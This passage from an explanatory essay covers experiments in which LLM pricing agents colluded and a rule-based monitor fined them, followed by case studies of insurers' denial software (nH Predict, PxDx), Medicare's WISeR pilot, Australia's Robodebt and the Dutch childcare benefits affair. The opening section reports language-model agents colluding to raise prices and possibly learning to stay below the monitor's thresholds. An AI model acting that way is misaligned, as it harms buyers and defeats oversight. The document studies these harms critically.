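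In *Institutional AI* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues tested penalties in a different market, where two firms choose how much of two goods to produce. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models had divided this kind of market, each concentrating on one good. The 2026 experiment used three models, alone and in pairs, and compared no rules, a written ban on collusion, and a system of monitoring and sanctions. Under the third, a program without any AI checked the quantities for signs of collusion. It first warned a firm, then fined it 35% to 100% of its profit for the round, and finally suspended it from the market.

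| Experiment | Measure | No intervention | Written warning or ban | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garra | Average price, as a share of the way from competitive to monopoly price | 57% | 24% | 8% |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Share of 90 runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Garra's figures are from the tests that used the instructions about profitability, and each rests on only seven runs. With the reminder that low prices sell more, prices were already slightly below the competitive level without any intervention. Adding a seller pushed prices below the competitive level for the new market, but that is more competition, which regulators can't create at will.

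Written rules did least to reduce collusion in the larger experiment, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the ban than without it. Sanctions worked much better, but the monitor still had to act in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines. It judged firms partly by how far they specialised and how concentrated each market was, which the researchers also used to score collusion. Agents may therefore have learned to stay below the monitor's thresholds, a risk that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge.

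Their condition for deterrence is that the chance of a sanction, multiplied by its size, is at least as large as the gain from colluding. Each landlord in the earlier example gained $4,700 a month, so the penalty would have to be at least $47,000 if the chance of being caught in any month were one in ten, and at least $470,000 if it were one in a hundred.

### Collusion that nobody intended

RealPage's software did what its landlord customers paid for, at tenants' expense. Aligning it more closely with the landlords' wishes would have made it more harmful. American law already recognised that harm as price-fixing, and the authorities could cite contracts, shared data and meetings as evidence. This supports the view that existing policy tools can deal with much of the problem, although the renters waited four years for an approved settlement.

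The simulated firms left no such evidence. Antitrust law generally requires an agreement, and two merchants who separately ask a chatbot to maximise profit have not made one. Fish and colleagues point out that a careful merchant might even ask the chatbot whether it would collude. When asked, GPT-4 answered that it would not. In the theoretical companion to the monitoring experiment, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) describe such collusion as the result of each agent faithfully pursuing its assigned goal.

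Officials have begun to hold firms responsible for the models they use. Daniel Glad of the Justice Department said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." A merchant that learns its software keeps prices high can reasonably be asked to change it, but the merchant may never find out, because it sees only a good profit.

Penalties based on prices instead of intentions would not require proof of an agreement. In both experiments, however, the researchers had designed the market, so they could calculate the competitive outcome exactly. A regulator would have to estimate it, as the economists did for rents, and would risk fining firms for price increases caused by higher costs.

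## Automated denial of health insurance claims

American health insurers promise to pay for necessary care, but they keep more of their income when they pay for less of it. They usually require doctors to request approval before giving expensive treatment, a step called prior authorization. Insurers now use prediction software in these reviews, and patients have begun to use AI to contest refusals. Much of the money at stake depends on most patients never appealing a refusal, as was the case before AI.

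The best evidence comes from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans. More than half of its members are in Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run. The government pays the insurer a fixed sum per member, so each refused service adds to its margin, although the plans must cover whatever traditional Medicare would. AHA's *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers refused 4.1 million requests that year, or 7.7%. Traditional Medicare refused a larger share, 22.9%, but required approval for very few services, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*.

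### nH Predict

After a fall or a stroke, an older patient often needs weeks of nursing and therapy in a skilled nursing facility. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth built nH Predict to estimate how many days a patient will need there. The program compares each patient with a database of about six million others (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*). According to naviHealth documents obtained by the news site STAT, managers wanted stays in 2023 to end within 1% of the estimate, which is less than five hours for a 20-day estimate, and staff who missed the target risked discipline.

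An estimate based on similar patients can be accurate on average even though many patients recover more slowly. The target made this average a limit on individual patients' coverage. In one 2019 case, the program projected 16.6 days and, according to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth refused further coverage on day 17.

UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. A spokesperson quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* called it a guide to the help a patient may need, and said these decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the member's plan.

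### The Senate investigation

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, includes the case of the 17th day. The report is based on more than 280,000 pages from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. The table shows the share of requests for three kinds of post-hospital care that each insurer initially refused.

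| Insurer | Skilled nursing, 2019 | Skilled nursing, 2022 | Inpatient rehabilitation, 2019 | Inpatient rehabilitation, 2022 | Long-term hospital, 2019 | Long-term hospital, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare | 1.4% | 12.6% | 43.6% | 71.4% | 53.7% | 83.7% |
| Humana | 7.1% | 6.3% | 55.4% | 51.3% | 57.3% | 61.4% |
| CVS | 18.8% | 19.7% | 39.3% | 48.1% | 61.7% | 72.5% |

UnitedHealthcare's denials of skilled nursing rose from about 3,000 to about 34,000 a year. Its denial rate for all services rose just from 7.3% to 7.6%, and regulators could see only that rate.

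naviHealth took over this work for UnitedHealthcare in 2021, so the timing fits the suspicion that software drove the increase. It doesn't prove it. CVS was already refusing almost a fifth of skilled nursing requests in 2019, and the Senate staff concede that human discretion could have produced the figures. Their more direct evidence concerns a different UnitedHealthcare model, which sorted requests into automatic approvals and cases for staff to review. In early tests, reviews became faster and refusals more frequent. The company's explanation was that the original reviewers had missed evidence against approval. That may be true, but a tool can be right every time and still tilt the results if it searches harder for reasons to refuse than for reasons to approve.

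The CVS documents show that the insurer chose what its software should aim for. CVS tested a model built to "Maximize Approvals" and found that it threatened profits by approving cases the company thought it should refuse. In 2022 CVS shelved a plan to require fewer prior authorizations because the change would lose too much in savings. Engineers could not have fixed this by making the software follow the company's wishes more closely.

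Some of the refused care was probably unnecessary. Several studies found that Medicare Advantage patients received less care after leaving the hospital than patients in traditional Medicare and did as well or better, for instance after hip fractures. Those studies mostly use data from 2018 or earlier, before UnitedHealthcare's denials increased.

### Cigna's bulk review

Cigna's system, PxDx, checks whether the procedure on a claim matches a diagnosis for which Cigna will pay, which requires no prediction. Company doctors can then reject the mismatches in batches. ProPublica reported in 2023 that they had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time.

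Cigna has replied that PxDx is simple sorting software which speeds up payment for routine, inexpensive tests. It also points out that patients have already had the test when the claim is reviewed, so a rejection leaves them with a bill but does not deny them care. Even so, doctors would need 25,000 hours to read 300,000 files for five minutes each. The cost of their time would once have made it pointless to contest so many small claims, much as the cost of labour once limited surveillance.

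### What an insurer saves when few patients appeal

The inspector general of the US health department studied requests for skilled nursing care to 19 insurers in June 2024. According to HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), the insurers refused 12% of the requests, patients or their doctors appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed refusals.

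Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 such requests and refuses 1,200. The Senate staff put the average cost of a nursing stay in 2022 at $14,650 and of 30 days of home care at $1,907. If every refused patient receives home care instead, the insurer saves $12,743 on each refusal that stands.

| Share of refusals appealed | Appeals | Refusals reversed | Refusals that stand | Insurer's saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
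| 18% (the actual rate) | 216 | 205 | 995 | $12.7 million |
| 50% | 600 | 570 | 630 | $8.0 million |
| 100% | 1,200 | 1,140 | 60 | $0.8 million |

In the first row, the insurer loses almost every appeal but still keeps 83% of what it would have saved with no appeals. Handling 216 appeals at $500 each would cost $108,000, which is small compared with those savings.

The lower rows assume that insurers would still reverse 95% of appealed refusals. This is doubtful, because patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The inspector general's staff examined a sample of refusals from 2019, including uncontested ones, and found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's rules. In the example, the insurer has already reversed 17% of its refusals, so the true share of wrongful refusals for skilled nursing could be anywhere from roughly 17% to 95%.

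KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests that insurers may also reverse refusals to protect a plan's star rating, a public quality score. If an insurer upholds a refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and a defeat there lowers the rating. Even for successful patients, a refusal delayed care by five to six days on average.

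naviHealth handled half of all the skilled nursing requests in the inspector general's study. It refused 14%, against 11% for insurers that did the work themselves and 9% for other contractors, and insurers reversed 97% of its refusals on appeal. The comparison doesn't adjust for differences between patients, but the higher reversal rate makes it harder to argue that naviHealth was simply better at spotting unnecessary stays.

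### The lawsuits

In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota. One patient, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate comes from the complaint. The figure is the share of contested refusals that patients won, so it can't be applied to the refusals nobody contested. The complaint also says that 0.2% of patients appeal, far below the official figures of 11.5% for all Medicare Advantage refusals in 2024 and 18% for skilled nursing.

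In 2025 a judge let the plaintiffs proceed with their contract claims, which allege that UnitedHealth broke its agreements with members by letting an algorithm do work it had promised clinicians would do. In March 2026 the court ordered the company to produce documents, granting at least part of the plaintiffs' requests in six of seven categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence for treating the case as a class action.

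The plaintiffs want compensation for overpriced premiums, arguing that members paid for clinicians' judgment and did not get it. UnitedHealth wants to add the defence that courts may not second-guess rates filed with a regulator. The *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) objects that the company raised this defence too late. Humana faces a similar suit over nH Predict, and Cigna faces one over PxDx. In late September, nearly three years after the Minnesota case began, all three companies were still defending themselves.

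### Medicare's WISeR pilot

In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began a pilot called WISeR that requires prior authorization for 41 types of service in six states. It covers treatments that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain. Private technology companies review the requests with the help of AI. Yaver (2026), a critic of the pilot, acknowledges the argument for it in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*. Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, which rewards them for ordering more.

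CMS pays each company a percentage of the savings from requests that do not lead to a paid claim. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes the safeguards: a human clinician must review every refusal, poor quality scores reduce a company's pay, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal.

The last safeguard is weak, because the most a company can lose on a wrongful refusal is its payment for it. In 2022, patients in traditional Medicare appealed 6.4% of refusals. If they appealed wrongful refusals at that rate and always won, a company would keep its payment on about 94 of every 100 wrongful refusals. To make wrongful refusals unprofitable on average, CMS would also have to fine the company nearly 15 times the payment for each one overturned.

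In the first six months of Medicare's prior-authorization pilot, patients in the pilot states had 15% fewer steroid injections than trends elsewhere predicted, and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports that the gap narrowed after the first three months. Hannah Neprash, who led the study, said it could not yet show whether the lost care was wasteful or necessary. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, views the pilot more favourably, noting that the targeted services are generally of low value and that use of other services did not change significantly.

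The program has been run poorly. In February CMS found 459 cases in New Jersey awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the company had three days to decide. Ohio's contractor missed even an extended deadline for opening its online portal. Sixteen hospitals in Washington State reported that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) also cites reports of harm to patients in records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained by suing CMS. Most of these are failures to do what the government wanted, closer to Ted's résumé screener than to Mark's feed. The payment formula is different because CMS chose it.

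A House committee approved a ban on funding the WISeR pilot, but in July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a repeal. The stopgap law that currently funds the government, including WISeR, expires on 11 December 2026.

### Appeals written with AI

Appealing a denial takes time and some knowledge of insurance rules, and the person appealing may be in the hospital. Free services such as Fight Health Insurance and Counterforce Health, and paid ones such as Claimable, use AI to draft appeal letters based on the denial and the patient's details. General chatbots can also draft these letters.

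Most figures on the success of AI appeal tools come from the companies that offer them. Claimable has reported winning about 80% of its appeals. KFF's figure for all Medicare Advantage appeals in 2024 is similar, with 80.7% succeeding at least in part. The two groups differ in their treatments and insurers, but these figures do not show that AI writes more convincing letters. AI is more likely to help by leading more people to appeal, though the official figures do not show this yet. Patients appealed 7.5% of Medicare Advantage refusals in 2019 and 11.7% in 2023, a rise that came before most of these tools existed, and 11.5% in 2024.

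The worked example suggests that insurers would gain much less from wrongful refusals if the appeal rate rose. But they could respond by predicting which refusals patients would appeal. In December 2022 a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to do this, with the stated aim of making the correct decision earlier. The Senate staff suspected that the company would correct the wrongful refusals that patients were likely to appeal and leave the others alone.

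Insurers have a strong incentive to refuse only the patients who won't appeal. If the insurer in the example could predict perfectly who would appeal, it would approve those 216 patients at once and refuse the other 984. It would save $12.5 million, slightly less than the original $12.7 million, but nobody would appeal, so the reversal rate that alarmed the inspector general would disappear from the statistics. The documents do not show that UnitedHealthcare did this. AI tools for patients would defeat this strategy only if they reached people who would not otherwise have appealed.

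More appeal letters may also only create more work. Insurers can use AI to answer them, and the independent reviewers who handle cases insurers won't concede have limited staff. In Medicare Advantage, star ratings still give insurers a reason to avoid independent review. Appeals are much rarer elsewhere, and members of plans sold under the Affordable Care Act appealed fewer than 1% of refusals in 2024, according to Word & Brown's *ACA Plans Denied 19% Of In-Network Claims In 2024*. The insurers' trade group, AHIP, attributes most refusals to faulty or duplicate claims and services outside the plan, and says that "an appeal is always available".

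### Rules that a clinician must decide

CMS told Medicare Advantage insurers in February 2024 that they may use AI to help predict the length of a stay, but must judge medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances. Since January 2025, California has barred insurers from letting AI deny care as medically unnecessary, and a licensed clinician must make that decision. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas have passed similar laws.

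These rules forbid software from refusing requests on its own, but the largest insurers, UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, all told Senate staff that their software could only approve requests and that people made every final refusal. Cigna's doctors did sign their rejections, but they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Requiring a person to decide has little effect when the clinician's employer sets a target or allows no time to read the file.

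The available figures show no fall in refusals after the federal rules took effect in January 2024. Humana refused 6.3% of skilled nursing requests in 2022 and 13.5% in June 2024, according to *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal. The June 2024 figure came only months after the federal rules and before the state laws, so stricter enforcement may still have some effect.

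The Senate staff wanted insurers to disclose how they use predictive tools and to write rules that keep predictions from swaying reviewers. CMS had already declined to make insurers report which AI tools they used, because it thought the information was not worth the effort. Regular audits of unappealed refusals would be a more direct check, since they would catch the cases on which an insurer now risks nothing. To know where to look, auditors would need data on refusals by type of service, which CMS expects to require only from 2027. KFF thinks those data will not be available for several years. Until then, another insurer could repeat UnitedHealthcare's ninefold increase without a noticeable change in its overall refusal rate.

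## Australia's Robodebt scheme

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme that became known as Robodebt. Its Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits service Centrelink, used an automated system to tell hundreds of thousands of people that it had paid them too much in earlier years. Anyone who could not disprove this had to pay the money back. The government was trying to save money at the expense of people on welfare, much as American health insurers save money on refusals that patients do not contest.

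The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, examined how the scheme began and why it lasted so long. It concluded that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal" and that officials had received warnings about its legality before the first letter went out.

### How averaging produced debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, so that support arrives when income is low. Recipients declared their earnings to Centrelink every fortnight. The tax office held earnings figures from employers, which often covered a whole year. According to the Royal Commission, Robodebt compared the two in four steps.

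1. A computer checked the income that employers had reported to the tax office against the income the person had declared to Centrelink.
2. If the figures differed, the department wrote to the person and told them to explain the difference online.
3. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference or simply agreed with the tax figure, the system divided the employer's total evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had given.
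4. Wherever this average was too high for the benefit the person had received, the system treated the excess benefit as a debt. The department could add a 10% penalty.

Suppose Anna earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year. She then loses her job and claims benefits for 13 fortnights, with no income. Her annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 over 26 fortnights. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$150, the system calculates that Centrelink overpaid her each fortnight by

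(1,000 − 150) × 0.5 = A$425.

Over 13 fortnights, that adds up to a debt of A$5,525, or about A$6,078 with the penalty. But Anna owes nothing, because she had no income while she was on benefits.

The table compares her with two other invented people who earn the same amount over the year. Ben works steadily and hides his wages while claiming benefits. Carla finds a few hours of work while on benefits and declares all her wages, so Centrelink has already cut her payment by A$75 a fortnight.

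| Person | Fortnightly income before claiming | Fortnightly income while on benefits | Income declared while on benefits | Debt the system finds | Debt really owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | A$2,000 | A$0 | A$0 | A$5,525 | A$0 |
| Ben | A$1,000 | A$1,000 | A$0 | A$5,525 | A$5,525 |
| Carla | A$1,700 | A$300 | A$300 | A$4,550 | A$0 |

Averaging gives exactly the right result for Ben, but only records of each fortnight's pay can distinguish him from Anna. The system would also have assessed Anna correctly if her employer had reported that she worked from July to December, because it would then have placed all her wages before her claim. But employers had to report only the tax year.

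People with irregular work were the most exposed, and they are also the most likely to need benefits for part of a year. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, pointed out in The Conversation that students were especially badly served because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. The department had evidence of the problem in its own files. In 2014 it compared debts calculated by averaging with debts that staff had worked out by hand, and just over 95% differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*.

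Robodebt did not use machine learning. The system matched two sets of records, divided and subtracted, whereas the risk model in the Dutch childcare benefits affair learned from past cases. Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, said it was "not technically an AI system". Robodebt is still a useful test of the argument about faithful AI, because amplifying an institution's faults and overloading its checks depend on how little effort its decisions take, and even very simple software can make those decisions.

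### What automation changed

For years before Robodebt, the department had matched its records with the tax office's and used a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Each year compliance officers took about 20,000 of the most suspicious files, looked for an explanation, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required employers to supply detailed pay records. Staff seldom used averaging, and when they did, the recipient had usually agreed that it matched their real income.

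Robodebt's first budget proposal covered 866,857 mismatches from three tax years. Officers would have needed 43 years to review them at the old pace. By late 2016 the department was challenging 20,000 people a week by letter, as many as it had once investigated in a year. Staff had already reviewed the files with the largest discrepancies from each of those three years, so they had probably found most of the money.

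The department saved the labour by making recipients do the investigating. They had to find payslips up to five years old, although the department's website had advised people to keep them for six months. Some employers had closed or would not help. Staff who designed the letters left out the compliance team's telephone number to push people towards the website.

Many people never answered the department's letters, which went to addresses on file that were often out of date. In trials in 2015, about 60% of recipients did not respond, a far higher share than the budget estimates had assumed. Answering was also risky. If someone like Anna logged on and truthfully confirmed that she had earned A$26,000 that year, the system averaged that income without warning her. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of everyone whose case had gone through the online system.

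Staff lost much of their ability to correct mistakes. In an account included in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a whistleblower explained that officers were "not allowed to check the results" against evidence that a person or employer had sent in earlier. The system also had ordinary faults, such as deleting declared income or counting one employer twice because its name appeared in two forms. Better engineering would have removed these faults, which resemble those of Ted's résumé screener, but averaging was part of the design.

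### Who knew

The idea came from the department's compliance branch, where managers were under pressure to carry out more reviews. A second ministry, the Department of Social Services, was responsible for welfare law. In late 2014 its lawyers advised that debts calculated by averaging income might not be consistent with that law, and its policy staff agreed.

In January 2015 a senior official in the Department of Human Services, Mark Withnell, rewrote a draft briefing so that it no longer mentioned averaging or any need to change the law. The Department of Social Services put back a warning about legislation. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, had promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". He signed the briefing on 20 February and agreed that the two departments should work on the necessary changes to the law.

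The government did not change the law. The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March, and was approved, said that the scheme needed no legislation and would not alter how the government assessed income. The Royal Commission thought that nobody closely involved could have believed this, since the number of reviews was the same as before and the promised savings were almost as large, at A$1.1 billion.

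Some frontline staff objected. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised the errors with her managers in 2016. In January 2017 she wrote directly to Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department, that "we should not be the ones stealing from our customers" (Shorten, *Don’t feel sorry for politicians & bureaucrats who facilitated unlawful robodebt scheme*). The department had not heeded her warnings when she retired that July, and her objections had not slowed the letters, which could go out without her.

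By then newspapers were reporting many false debts, and the main association of welfare charities had explained to Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, why averaging was faulty. The Royal Commission considers that the government should have abandoned or drastically changed the scheme at this point. Instead, the government defended it. Tudge improved the website and the letters but kept averaging, although, in the Royal Commission's judgment, he knew it was producing inaccurate debts.

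The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the federal government, was the first of two outside checks that had a chance to stop the scheme in 2017. When his office asked for legal advice on averaging, the Department of Social Services sent a new opinion supporting the practice and withheld the one from 2014. When the office pressed again, the department handed over the old opinion but falsely claimed that the scheme had changed since. The Ombudsman reported in April that the system's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers quoted that report for the next two years.

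The second was the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where people could contest a debt. On 8 March 2017 a member ruled that income averaging alone could not prove a debt, and other members came to the same view. The department followed each ruling in the case concerned and did not appeal, but it kept averaging other people's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so the next person to receive a letter was unlikely to hear of them. The American insurers treat appeals much as the department did.

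More warnings followed in 2018. In April, Terry Carney, a law professor who had sat on the tribunal, published a legal critique. In August, the law firm Clayton Utz told the Department of Social Services in a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible. The department paid for the draft but never had it completed.

### The court cases of 2019

Two women challenged the scheme's legality in the Federal Court. After Madeleine Masterton sued in February 2019, the department recalculated her debt and reduced it to zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. In March its own lawyers advised that she had a good chance of winning. That same month Renée Leon, who had succeeded Campbell, told the Ombudsman that the legal position was "not uncertain", and he removed a passage on legality from his second report.

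The department then took five months to put the question to the Solicitor-General, the government's senior barrister. In September he advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person's earnings had been steady. The second case, brought by Deanna Amato, ended in November when the government agreed to a court declaration to the same effect. On 19 November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts from averaged income alone.

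Five years had passed since the first legal advice, and two years and eight months since the March 2017 ruling. Throughout that time, the government had avoided a contested judgment on income averaging.

### Refunds, deaths and compensation

In 2020 the government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people, nearly A$2,000 each on average, and cancelled A$1.75 billion of debts. Counts of those affected vary. The Australian Greens' *Robodebt* gives 453,000 people with debts, while Prime Minister Albanese's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, refers to more than 500,000 victims.

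The government had expected the wider package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. According to the Greens' page, the Royal Commission put the scheme's net cost to the government at A$565 million.

*‘Grossly disappointing’* (Michael West Media, 2026) reports that Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne, lost A$11,500 from her bank account without warning in 2017. The department could also withhold part of a current benefit or take a tax refund. It did not explain in its notices how it had calculated the debt.

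Some people who received these demands died by suicide. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died, and examined a third death, which appeared to have resulted from a letter sent in 2017. It was confident there had been others. Services Australia, the agency that replaced the department, had no figures on such deaths, and the Royal Commission accepted that reliable ones would be hard to collect. Tudge knew by July 2017 of at least two deaths in which families had named the scheme as a factor, but did not order a full review.

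Recipients settled a class action in November 2020 for A$1.2 billion, according to The New Daily (2023). Most of that was refunds and cancelled debts, and only A$112 million was compensation. In September 2025, after the Royal Commission had exposed what officials knew, the government agreed to pay A$475 million more. A year later it prepared a law to exempt compensation for about 125,000 people from tax and income tests, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Without the income-test exemption, the compensation could have reduced people's welfare payments.

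### Findings against officials

The Royal Commission put its recommendations about individuals in a sealed chapter, and several bodies then investigated. In 2024, SBS reported, a public service inquiry found that Campbell had broken the code of conduct 12 times and Leon 13 times. The inquiry also found breaches by ten officials it did not name.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate the six people referred to it. Its inspector then found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest, and a different official took over. The resulting report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), published in March, found serious corrupt conduct by two people. Withnell had intentionally misled officials in the Department of Social Services about averaging while they prepared the Cabinet proposal. Serena Wilson, a deputy head of that department, had intentionally misled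 the Ombudsman.

The corruption inquiry cleared the other four, including Campbell and Morrison. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the inquiry blamed shortcomings in the departments for Morrison's failure to notice the misleading advice. The Royal Commission had been harsher. It thought Campbell had known that the proposal would mislead Cabinet. She denied this and called her failure to correct it an oversight. The Royal Commission also held that Morrison, by not asking an obvious question, had allowed Cabinet to be misled.

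Nobody referred by that route will face charges. The National Anti-Corruption Commission explains that Withnell and Wilson made their most important admissions to its investigators, and that the law bars prosecutors from using such evidence. The remaining evidence was not enough to prove the case beyond reasonable doubt.

### Whether the software mattered

One interpretation of Robodebt places almost all the blame on people rather than technology. Nataliya Ilyushina, a researcher quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, says that "it is not the machine that failed". People chose the rule, hid it from Cabinet and defended it, while the software did what the department had designed it to do.

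The scheme's history supports this reading more than its nickname suggests. Robodebt started in July 2015 as a manual programme, a year before the online system, and staff were already using averaging on a much larger scale than before. In early 2017 Tudge put a manual step back in front of every averaged debt, but averaging remained the basis of between 52% and 66% of debts over the next three financial years. Having a person in the process gave no protection while the unlawful rule stayed in place, because a clerk who applies such a rule produces an unlawful debt just as a computer does.

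Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023), in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, put more weight on the danger of replacing human oversight with automation. The planning of the scheme supports their case best. The labour of checking had limited how many people the department could pursue, and the forecast savings depended on hundreds of thousands of reviews that would cost almost nothing in wages. If officers had still had to obtain pay records for every case, the proposal would have needed a huge staff and shown much smaller savings, and Cabinet would have had little reason to approve it.

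But the automation was not nearly as cheap as forecast. The website worked so badly that the department had to hire large numbers of temporary staff to answer questions, and from 2018 it used workers from labour-hire firms. The scheme never came close to saving what was promised. Automation therefore does more to explain how a bad idea became a national programme than why it survived for almost three years after its faults were public. A better explanation for its survival is that ministers and senior officials did not want to give up the savings or admit that the scheme was unlawful.

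It is also unclear whose wishes the system served. Most of Cabinet had approved a scheme that supposedly would not change how the government assessed income, so it did something they had not agreed to, but it worked as the department had planned. This difference matters less after January 2017, because the ministers in charge knew about the false debts and carried on, as Mark did with his polarising feed. A more accurate system would not have suited them, because it would have cleared people like Anna and Carla, and the budgeted savings depended on charging them.

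The two readings call for different remedies, and Australia has made more progress on the first. The Royal Commission recommended that every budget proposal include any legal advice on whether it needs new legislation, and that officials have a duty to help the Ombudsman. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has carried out the recommendations on both subjects, and thinks this should be enough to prevent the same kind of corruption.

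Automation itself has received less attention. The Royal Commission recommended a common legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review and published rules that outside experts could test. It also asked the government to consider setting up a body to audit such systems. According to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, in 2023 the government accepted these recommendations or agreed to them in principle, but said only that it would consider a framework. *No more Robodebt* (Wright, 2026) describes a private member's bill from September 2026 that would make transparency, human oversight and rights of review compulsory, as automated decisions spread to aged care and disability support.

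## The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch parents can get a benefit from the tax authority towards the cost of registered childcare. For about a decade, the tax authority demanded a whole year's benefit back from parents over mistakes as small as a missing signature, and treated many of them as fraudsters. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. As in Robodebt, the state pursued people who could seldom defend themselves. But the Dutch tax authority also used a self-learning model that scored applicants partly on nationality, so popular accounts often blame the whole affair on a discriminatory algorithm.

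The official inquiries examined different parts of the affair. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), by a committee of the Dutch House of Representatives, covers the repayment rules and fraud investigations but not the risk model. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, examines the use of nationality. *Blind voor mens en recht* ("blind to people and the law", 2024), the House's report from a second parliamentary inquiry, covers fraud policy across the welfare state. Together, the reports indicate that the model helped determine whose papers staff checked, but that the amount a family lost depended on a rule that involved no AI.

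### The all-or-nothing rule

The benefit covers part of the childcare bill, with the share depending on income, and parents pay the rest. The tax authority pays in advance and settles the amount later. In the early years it sometimes checked a claim up to five years after paying it. Parents who could not prove they had paid their full contribution lost the benefit for the entire year.

Suppose two parents, Sara and Tom, each have a childcare bill of €12,000. Sara earns little, so the benefit covers 90% of her bill. Tom earns more, so it covers 40% of his. Each underpays their own contribution by €100.

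| | Sara | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit received | €10,800 | €4,800 |
| Own contribution due | €1,200 | €7,200 |
| Own contribution paid | €1,100 | €7,100 |
| Repayment under the all-or-nothing rule | €10,800 | €4,800 |
| Repayment in proportion to the costs paid | €90 | €40 |

In the last row, the benefit is the same percentage as before, applied to the €11,900 that the childcare provider received. The all-or-nothing rule costs Sara 120 times as much. It also costs her more than twice what it costs Tom for the same mistake, because the poorest parents receive the largest benefits. If she had made the mistake three years in a row, she would owe €32,400. The chair of the second inquiry mentioned a letter demanding €125,000, according to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*.

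Parliament had never clearly asked for this rule. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on bills and is the highest court for benefits disputes, recommended a hardship clause for extreme cases. The government refused, in effect because the benefits service had to work like a machine to handle so many payments. In 2009 the service asked the government's lawyer whether it could reduce the benefit to zero when a parent had not paid their contribution. He thought a proportionate reduction was possible and called the strict reading "arguable". The service chose the strict reading, then extended it from unpaid contributions to administrative errors.

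The 2020 committee found that Lodewijk Asscher, the minister responsible for childcare policy from 2012, did not know how many parents the rule affected. The government has since recognised tens of thousands of parents as victims of the affair, though not all of them because of this rule.

### The courts that upheld it

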